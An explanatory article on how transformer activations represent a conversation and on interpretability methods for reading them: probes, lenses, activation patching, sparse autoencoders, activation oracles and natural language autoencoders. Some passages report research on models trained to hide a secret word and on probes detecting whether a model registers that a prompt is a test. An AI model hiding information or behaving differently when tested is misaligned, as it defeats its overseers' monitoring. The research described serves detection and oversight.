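# How a transformer's activations represent a conversation, and whether they support step-by-step reasoning

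## What is a transformer's internal state, and where does a conversation sit in it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on everything written so far. A sampling procedure picks one, and the program runs again on the lengthened text. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced by Google researchers in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which rework them until the last layer produces the probabilities. Every word a chatbot writes is computed from these intermediate vectors, so anything the model has worked out about a conversation without writing it down must be in them. The transformer's design strictly limits which vectors can affect which others.

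### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. The first step is to look up the embedding of every token in the text. These embeddings don't yet depend on context, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

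The layers bring in the context. They share one design, but each has its own weights (the numbers that training sets), and each adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. One running vector thus passes upward through the layers at every token position, and researchers call it the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write it $h_p^{(\ell)}$, for position $p$ after $\ell$ layers, with $\ell = 0$ standing for the embedding. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer performs two additions:

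$$\hat h_p^{(\ell)} = h_p^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attention}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_p^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$$h_p^{(\ell+1)} = \hat h_p^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\hat h_p^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. One set of learned weights computes a query from the vector at position $p$, and two other sets compute a key and a value from the vector at $p$ and at every earlier position. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. If the query at "she" matches the key at "sister" far better than any other key, the output at "she" is almost entirely the value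 from "sister". Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; other procedures draw one at random according to the probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

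### The grid of layers and positions

A transformer's hidden states form a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer, and the whole grid is the model's internal state. It follows from the two equations that attention in any layer reads only vectors from the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. Whatever layer $\ell$ computes can therefore reach only higher layers, at the same position or later ones. In the grid below, only the marked cells can use a result computed at layer 2 and position 2.

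| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | | can read | can read | can read |
| Layer 3 | | can read | can read | can read |
| Layer 2 | | result | | |
| Layer 1 | | | | |

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, describes the rule as an odd restriction on a computer program. The program runs once for each token, and its memory is divided into numbered blocks, one per layer. It must visit the blocks in order, once each. At each block, it writes to the cell for its own position and then reads the cells for all positions so far. On the text "Fido is a", the first block holds a representation of each word computed without using the other two. Later blocks hold representations that have been processed more, but by the time the program can read them, it has few steps left to use them.

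When the model starts on a new token, the bottom layers of the new column cannot use the top of the previous column, even though it is already complete. This seems wasteful during generation, but the restriction allows parallel training. Because no cell depends on a higher cell to its left, the hardware can compute the first row for an entire document at once, then the second row, and so on. Recurrent networks, the older design, had to finish one word before starting the next, and nostalgebraist credits the parallelism with most, perhaps all, of the transformer's advantage over them.

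The drawback is that only one path leads from the top of the grid back to the bottom. The last layer's output goes only to the vocabulary matrix, the sampler picks a token, and that token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next column. A conclusion that first forms at layer 30 is available to layer 31 at every later position, but layers 1 to 30 can build on it only if it affects the choice of token. This limits how many steps can build on one another before a token appears. Experimental looped designs loosen the limit by running some layers more than once per token.

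### A two-turn chat

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her sister Ana is moving to Lisbon, and the chatbot replies with advice about visas. The software feeds the exchange to the model as one sequence of tokens, including markers that open and close each turn and identify whose turn it is. Each marker token has an embedding and a column of hidden states, and attention at later positions can read from that column just as it can from an ordinary word's. Some formats label more than the speaker. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with downloadable weights, a message also belongs to a channel, one for reasoning and another for the final answer, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

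A single forward pass fills all the columns for the user's first message together. The reply then adds one column per token. When the user asks which language Ana should learn, the software appends the question, with its markers, and the grid gains perhaps a dozen columns on the right. The old columns don't change, because nothing in them can depend on anything to their right. The hidden states above "Lisbon" were therefore computed without the question, and whether they contain anything about Portuguese depends on what the layers extracted at the time. Any new inference about Ana takes place in the new columns, which can attend to all the old ones.

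None of this persists in the model itself between turns. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless." A developer who manages the history by hand resends the earlier user and assistant messages with each new one. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the model has only the text of the conversation and whatever grid the software computes from that text or has saved from the previous turn.

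### Why the cache adds no information

The software keeps the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer. Attention needs these to compute a new column. Old columns never change, so the software can reuse their keys and values instead of rerunning the model over the whole conversation for each new token.

The cache adds no memory beyond the transcript, because if it were deleted, the same forward pass over the text would restore it. Each key or value is a hidden state multiplied by fixed weights (keys are also rotated by an angle that encodes position), and the hidden states depend only on the text and the weights.

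Qasim and colleagues checked this on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma lines. First they recomputed the keys and values at each layer from the residual stream and compared them with the cached ones. In every layer with ordinary attention, the two matched bit for bit. Then they had each model write 30 tokens twice, once with a cache and once reprocessing the full text at every step. All six models produced identical tokens both ways, and generation without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This second test was small, with one prompt and 30 tokens, but the conclusion already follows from how a transformer works, so the test mainly guards against implementation errors.

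A correct reimplementation for Gemma 3 4B would also need only the text, but it would have to account for the model's sliding window. In 29 of the model's 34 layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, whose location depends only on token positions. In those layers, the recomputed values matched but the keys did not, which the paper attributes to position numbers that count from the start of the window. A cache-free procedure that ignored the window also cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing.

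The same paper also makes a stronger-sounding claim, that the residual stream has a "Markov" property: given the residual vectors of every position at any one layer, $\{h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\}$, the probabilities for the next token depend on nothing else in the history. Attention in the layers above still reads from the vectors at all the other positions, so the property does not imply that the newest token's vector sums up the conversation so far. For $\ell = 0$, the set is the embedded text, and the property means only that the output depends on the text.

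The result of the supporting experiment is just as close to a truism. Qasim and colleagues ran two questions through SmolLM2-135M, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language of France. At each layer in turn, they replaced the French run's residual stream with the Australian run's and let the computation continue. The output exactly matched the Australian run's at all 30 layers, with "Canberra" as the answer. Qasim and colleagues point out that after the swap, nothing of the French question remains to affect the output. The experiment doesn't show which positions carried the word "Australia" or when the model retrieved "Canberra".

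To save memory, the paper proposes storing one residual vector per token instead of the token's keys and values. On Gemma 3 4B, this takes 5 KiB per token rather than 136 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A residual vector directly determines the keys and values of its own layer, but those of higher layers also depend on other positions. The token's vector alone is therefore not enough to restore them, and the model has to run the layers in between over the text again.

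A transformer run with a cache can give slightly different results from the same transformer run without one, because the software adds numbers in a different order and rounding can make the sum depend on that order. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In a controlled test on 600 problems per model, the two methods picked different tokens at a rate of 1.03% to 1.15% with 16-bit arithmetic and 0% with 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding should produce this pattern, since a tiny discrepancy changes the choice only where two candidate tokens are almost tied.

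The paper's main result goes much further. The two versions diverged in all 31,500 pairs of runs, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) above 10. Rounding alone probably can't explain that, because Chodavarapu and Xu put the relative error of each sum at about 0.036%, and their controlled test gave an average divergence of only 0.11 to 0.12. Part of the gap may come from comparing the runs after their texts already differed. Neither figure is evidence that the cache holds facts about a conversation that the text lacks.

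### How much fits through each channel

Information can therefore move through the grid from one token to the next by two routes, and one can carry far more than the other. A sampled token is one choice from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has about 130,000 entries, a typical order of magnitude, the token carries at most 17 bits, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072.

For the other route, take DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the six models above and one trained to write out its reasoning. It has 28 layers, and its residual vector has 1,536 numbers of 16 bits each, so a single hidden state occupies 24,576 bits, over a thousand times the 17 bits of the token. The cache holds a key and a value for each of two key-value heads in every layer, at 128 numbers apiece and two bytes per number:

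$$2 \times 28 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 = 28{,}672 \text{ bytes, or 28 KiB per token.}$$

A conversation of 4,000 tokens then takes up about 109 MiB. The figure depends heavily on the model's design. Qwen3-0.6B has fewer than half as many parameters, but it uses 112 KiB per token because it has eight key-value heads instead of two. A common design for models of around 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, eight key-value heads and a residual vector of 4,096 numbers. For that design, the same formula gives 128 KiB per token and 500 MiB for 4,000 tokens.

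These figures are capacities, and the state may hold far less information. Anyone with the weights can regenerate all 109 MiB from the 4,000 tokens, which take up less than 9 kilobytes at 17 bits each, so in the information-theoretic sense the state adds nothing to the text. But it can store the results of computation, such as a resolved pronoun, a retrieved fact or an intermediate sum, in a form that later columns can read without repeating the work. The wide route carries these results only sideways to later columns and upward to higher layers, so they can return to the first layer only through the 17-bit route.

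### Chain of thought, and what deleting it removes

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes as text before its answer. Developers now routinely train models to write one and usually hide it from the user. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the company's older models o3 and o4-mini as producing an "internal chain of thought", of which users see only a summary. "Internal" here means hidden from the user. In the grid, a reasoning token is an ordinary column, picked by the sampler, and its embedding enters at the bottom. OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models notes that these tokens take up room in the context window (the maximum length of text that a model can process) and are billed as output.

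Products have often deleted this reasoning text once the turn was over. Suppose that in the Lisbon chat the model had compared three visas in its reasoning, and that its visible reply named only the winner. Deletion removes the comparison and the columns above it, and it also changes the hidden states above the words that stay. When the model first wrote the reply, attention at each token could read from the reasoning, so the hidden states above the name of the winning visa may have carried some trace of why the other two were rejected. After the deletion, the software recomputes the reply's columns from the shortened text, so the same words get different hidden states, without that trace. If the user now asks what was wrong with the second visa, the model has to work it out again, and it may arrive at a different reason from the one it used the first time.

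By default, OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 don't receive the reasoning from earlier turns as input to the next turn, while GPT-5.6 models do where it is available. Developers can choose either behaviour on models that support the setting, but reasoning does not transfer between model families. OpenAI's *Model guidance* says that keeping earlier reasoning improves quality over several turns and makes caching more efficient, and recommends dropping it when it is no longer relevant. The caching benefit is consistent with the grid, since removing text from the middle of a conversation makes every stored column to its right useless. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tells developers to drop earlier reasoning messages after a final answer.

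Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher keep the reasoning from earlier turns, and that Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models strip it. An older version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described automatic stripping as the general rule, but this now holds only for the older models.

Even where a product keeps the reasoning, long conversations eventually exceed the context window. A common remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary and starts a new grid from it. In the simplest form of compaction, no earlier reasoning survives, and the model "thinks afresh" on the compacted conversation, as Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 puts it. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that this works about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads, and that it trains its models on long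 tasks with the same method. It advises against compacting while the model is waiting for the result of a tool call, such as a file search, so that the model can finish that step with the reasoning that led to the call still available.

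## How can anyone tell what a hidden state encodes, and whether the model uses it?

In the Lisbon chat, nobody can tell just by looking at the vector above "Lisbon" whether it encodes "Portuguese". Researchers have to test whether an observer can work out "Portuguese" from the vector's numbers and, separately, whether the model's later computations depend on that information. A hidden state may contain information that no later layer uses, just as a tree's rings hold a record of past rainfall that a botanist can read but the tree doesn't use.

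Whether information can be decoded from a hidden state also depends on the decoder. Hidden states preserve much of the text, so a strong decoder can recover the text and work out the answer itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to reconstruct prompts from the model's activations. They then gave each reconstruction, with a question, to an ordinary copy of the model. That copy answered 82% of questions about national currencies correctly without access to the activations. A strong decoder's success therefore doesn't show that the original model had worked out the answer, so researchers often start with a weak decoder.

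### Linear probes and control tasks

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. Suppose they want to know whether the state above a city's name encodes that the city is in Portugal. They run the model on sentences about many cities and save the state above each name at one layer. They label the Portuguese cities 1 and the others 0, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$:

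$$P(\text{Portugal} \mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The dot product measures how far the state extends along the direction $w$, and the sigmoid turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. If the probe does much better on new cities than a constant guess, the property is linearly decodable at that layer.

High accuracy can still come from the probe's own learning. In part-of-speech tagging, the same words appear in the training and test sentences, so a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", whether or not the state encodes the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag,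 so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears, and trained the same kind of probe on the relabelled text. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe with 97% on real tags and 95% on random ones may have learned little more than which tag goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

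Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states don't help a probe predict random labels. A random tag depends only on the word, which the state usually encodes.

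A control therefore has to test for the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in a chain of thought, so that position alone could not explain a probe's success. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

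The main objection to probes, that the model may ignore what they find, applies even with a perfect control. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) mention Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate answer to a two-step question but often failed to apply it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can change the state, for example by deleting the component of $h$ along $w$, and then run the remaining layers. If the answer changes as they predicted, the model was probably using that direction. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the information or stored another copy elsewhere.

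### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to a state from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between didn't exist:

$$\text{logit lens: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big) \qquad \text{tuned lens: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + c_\ell)\big)$$

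Here $W_U$ is the vocabulary matrix and "norm" is the rescaling step applied before it. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens might show "Paris" among the top words some layers before the final one.

The method assumes that middle layers encode words in the same way as the last layer. Where they don't, the lens produces nonsense even when the information is there. The lens also outputs only single tokens, so it can't directly express an idea like "the user is joking", which has no token of its own. Later layers can suppress a word that scores highly at layer 20, so a high score doesn't prove that the word contributed to the answer.

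The tuned lens corrects for the difference in encoding. For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $c_\ell$ to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens is therefore a kind of probe whose label is the final answer. Like other probes, it can learn to use any pattern in the state that predicts "Paris", so it may show "Paris" at a layer where the model has not yet retrieved it. The J-lens, a related method, identifies which words a state makes the model more likely to say.

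### Swapping France for China

Activation patching tests use directly, by copying a hidden state from one run into another. A small example has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The capital of China is" and save the state above "China" after layer 10.
2. Run it on "The capital of France is" and, after layer 10, overwrite the state above "France" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Beijing" with those from an unpatched run.

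| Most probable word after the patch | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| "Beijing" | Something in that state that differs between the two prompts is enough to switch the answer, and later layers use it. |
| "Paris", with "Beijing" much more probable than before | The state contributes, but other cells of the grid still carry information about France. |
| "Paris", with no change | By layer 10, the answer no longer depends on the difference in this cell. The state may still encode the country. |
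| "Rome", or nonsense | The patch disrupted the computation, so it gives no evidence about what the state encodes. |

The first result doesn't show whether the state encoded "China" or already "Beijing". A researcher can test this by copying the same state into "The main language of France is". If the model now answers "Chinese", the state encoded the country, or at least more than its capital.

Partial effects need a measure. Let $d$ be the score of "Beijing" minus the score of "Paris" before softmax. The share of the effect that one patch produces is then

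$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{France}}}{d_{\text{China}} - d_{\text{France}}}$$

If $d$ is −6 in the France run, 6 in the China run and 0 after the patch, $r$ is 0.5 and the two capitals are tied.

The grid's structure fixes $r$ at both ends. A patch at layer 0 swaps the embeddings, which is the same as swapping the words, so $r$ must be 1. A patch after the last layer must give $r = 0$, because the output comes from the column above "is" and no attention layers remain to move information there from the column above "France". The layer where $r$ falls is informative, because by then the later columns have picked up the country.

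Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of replacing the state. A researcher averages the states at the token "China" over many sentences, subtracts the average for "France", and adds the difference $v$ to the state in a new run, $h \to h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answer changes to "Beijing", adding the direction is sufficient to cause that change. Removing the direction tests whether the model depends on it. Neither result shows that the model would produce such a vector on its own.

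Both methods can create hidden states that the model never produces when it reads ordinary text. After a patch at layer 10, the column above "is" may already contain traces of France while the column beside it encodes China. Researchers limit the problem by using prompts that differ in one word, keeping $\alpha$ small and comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. A patch that only damaged the computation could easily turn "Paris" into nonsense, but it would rarely turn both "Paris" into "Beijing" and "French" into "Chinese". Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because researchers may have changed the right state at the wrong layer.

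### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Patching a whole state moves everything in it at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split the state into parts. It is a small network with many more internal units than the state has dimensions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises error in the reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second penalises activity, so each state is reconstructed as a sum of a few columns of $W_d$. These columns are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical pattern.

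*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) emphasises that training does not reward readable features. A person or another model names each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it most, and the name may describe something that only correlates with the feature's role.

Attribution graphs estimate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. Šekrst and Geld describe a test in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through a "Texas" feature to "Austin". When the researchers swapped that feature for a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a more readable network trained to imitate the original, and this replacement model may compute its answers differently. But the swap changed the original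 model's output, so it is better evidence than the graph alone.

A graph can also separate information that is merely present from information that decides the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. In the graph, features for both "91" and "92" were active, but the "91" feature, computed while the model read the question, outweighed the "92" feature.

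Linear probes and SAEs look for directions, but some information may not lie along a single direction. For example, a model could arrange the days of the week in a circle. Failing to find a direction is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent. This limitation does not undermine a positive result supported by controls and a successful intervention. Patching a whole state does not assume linearity. Non-linear probes can detect curved patterns, but their greater flexibility also makes it easier for them to learn the task themselves.

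### Putting activations into words

Language models can themselves decode hidden states. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, copies a hidden state into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and has a model continue the text. LatentQA, from the same year, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

Activation oracles extend LatentQA by training on more varied tasks. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used about a million examples: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the words before or after the activations. At a placeholder token, the software rescales each activation $v$ to the length of the existing state $h$ and adds it, $h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, v / \lVert v \rVert$. One test used other researchers' models, trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the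 time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. Another test used biographical facts that a model had learned in training, with only the person's name in the prompt. Accuracy was about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle recovered some real information, but it was wrong in most cases. It also frequently answers when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

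A verbaliser's correct answer may also come from the original text or the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than from the hidden state. In six categories of factual questions, Li and colleagues compared such verbalisers with the same model given only the original text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA method averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. On Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. When the verbaliser had knowledge that the target model lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer. Such tests can't show that a verbaliser has read anything beyond the prompt.

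Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) work without a question. A verbaliser writes a free-form description of one activation, and a reconstructor, which sees only that description, tries to rebuild the activation. Nobody knows in advance what the activation encodes, so Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* judges the description by how accurately the activation is rebuilt. Accuracy is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is exact. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

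They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. One description suggested that Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them, which worked about half the time. But a vector built from text that repeatedly mentions mice might simply promote the word "mouse", so in a second test they edited a word that was not itself the intended output. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. Steering with the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

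The descriptions still contain false claims at a rate the paper calls substantial, and that rate stays roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a specific source that does not appear in the text. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't establish which details of a description are true, because a description may identify an activation without explaining what it does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related point on one released NLA. Its reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original description above a version with a single claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and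 a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. The original descriptions came from the NLA itself, so some may already have contained errors.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in NLA descriptions by rewarding accuracy in a short final phase of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also give better evidence that NLA descriptions add information beyond what a model can read from the text. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. The verbaliser may be doing part of the inference, since it is a trained copy of the same model.

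Showing what the model uses is a harder test for such tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours in *Would this change your answer?* and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". They then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone.

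The tools' outputs almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA outputs explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither better inputs nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the result. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

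## Which features of the preceding text are encoded, and at which layers and positions?

In the Lisbon chat, the column above "Lisbon" begins as an embedding, which identifies only the token. At the last layer, it yields the model's prediction of the word after "Lisbon". Researchers have probed the layers in between for features ranging from word order to the writer's mood. They find a rough order: the token and its neighbours in the early layers, grammar and more abstract content in the middle, and the predicted next word at the top. Because models have different numbers of layers, studies often give a layer's depth as a percentage, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%.

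### Tokens, word pieces and the length of a line

A probe can easily read a token's identity at layer 0. BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words, also adds a position vector to each token's embedding. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that information about word order declines around layer 4 of the 12-layer version. Many newer models rotate queries and keys instead of adding position vectors, so position affects their hidden states only through attention.

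Attention also has to combine tokens into words. If a tokenizer splits "Lisbon" into "Lis" and "bon", the column above "Lis" can encode at best a guess at the city, because it can't depend on later tokens. The column above "bon" is the first that can represent the whole word, and it can do so only after attention has brought in information from "Lis".

Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes another low-level feature, the number of characters since the last line break. To predict where a line ends in fixed-width text, a model has to add up the lengths of its tokens without receiving their letters as input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found that a linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in this count.

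Interventions showed that the model uses the count. Deleting a six-dimensional part of the state had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. On a line of 42 characters, swapping in the average state for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

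### Grammar and the pipeline of 2019

Before neural networks became standard, language software processed a sentence in stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, grouped words into phrases, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally matched expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Ana" and "she" (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that the 24 layers of BERT-large encode this information in the same order.

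For each of several language tasks, researchers trained a series of probes on BERT. The first probe could use only the embeddings, and each later probe could use one more layer, which showed where accuracy rose. On average, it rose earliest for parts of speech and latest for coreference. Syntactic information was mostly in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. The embeddings alone gave 89% of part-of-speech labels correctly, so the layers above mattered mainly for ambiguous words. The researchers did not intervene on the activations to test whether BERT uses this information.

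The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers classified "toronto" as a place. Probes on higher layers identified it as what "he" smoked and then reclassified it as an organisation, the sports team, so the semantic role corrected the entity type even though it is usually resolved later.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found part-of-speech information in more layers than the peak in accuracy suggests. *A Primer in BERTology* disputes a study that had placed meaning in the higher layers, because performance on only one of the study's semantic tasks peaked at the last layer, while performance on three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. BERT reads text in both directions, which a chatbot's model can't do. But a survey, *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), also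 found the middle layers most syntactic in GPT-2, OpenAI's left-to-right model from 2019.

### Topic, sentiment and truth

There is evidence that language models both encode sentiment and use that encoding. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared the hidden states at positive and negative adjectives in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. They found a single direction that separates the two groups. For tokens at the extremes of this direction, the sentiment indicated by their position matched GPT-4's classification in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method used to fit the direction.

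The value along this direction depends on context. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" starts out negative and turns positive within ten layers. The direction transferred best from artificial examples to real film reviews near the middle of the model. To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the direction from every state. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

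A sentiment direction fitted only to English adjectives also picked out positive and negative words in the French opening of *Harry Potter*. This was an illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the model represents sentiment partly independently of language. The model must also encode that the text is French, or it couldn't continue in French, but the example doesn't show where.

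Probes for emotion in newer models also tend to work best well before the last layer. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at 50% depth in LLaMA 3.2-3B and 75% in Qwen3-4B. A classifier can reach much of the same accuracy from the words alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), where chance was 10%, the best probe identified the emotion in 63.6% of texts, nine percentage points more than the 54.6% reached by a classifier that only weighed the words in each text.

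Probe accuracy may peak at a later layer for topic than for sentiment. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports topic accuracy of 95.3% at layer 23 of 28 in the model Dream and 95.7% at layer 28 of 32 in LLaDA. Both are diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so the layers may differ in an ordinary chatbot. Probe accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the models use the topic.

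*Negative Before Positive* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark (2023) with finding a direction for truth in intermediate layers. Patching gives evidence that a model uses encoded truth values in a narrower case, where the prompt itself sets them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts for Qwen3-8B that contain facts, a logical expression and a question. Patches had the most effect at the token that gives a fact's truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the question in late layers.

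### Whether the text is a test

A hidden state can also encode the model's situation, such as whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed 35 open models for this distinction. Probes worked best at a median depth of 46%, and very few models peaked beyond the midpoint. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead found peaks at middle to late depth in five of six models. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, a probe on the last token worked only in the first few layers.

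Such probes may detect a prompt's format rather than whether it is a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applied standard probes to prompts that had the format of a benchmark but the content of ordinary use. At every layer, the probes classified more than 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on data that separated format from context learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use, so the activations do encode the difference, but a high score from a standard probe is weak evidence that they do.

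The evidence that models use the features they encode is weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that adding the test direction at a single layer changed its measure of behaviour by at most 0.017 in three models. The paper takes this to mean that an intervention has to cover several layers, and its main experiments do so.

### Why the layer order is loose

Each layer adds to the residual stream and rarely erases what is there, so a feature that appears at layer 5 may still be readable at layer 25. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured how much the residual stream at the last token changes across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Even in early layers, activations before and after a step had a correlation above 0.8. The residual stream changed fastest in the final third of the model.

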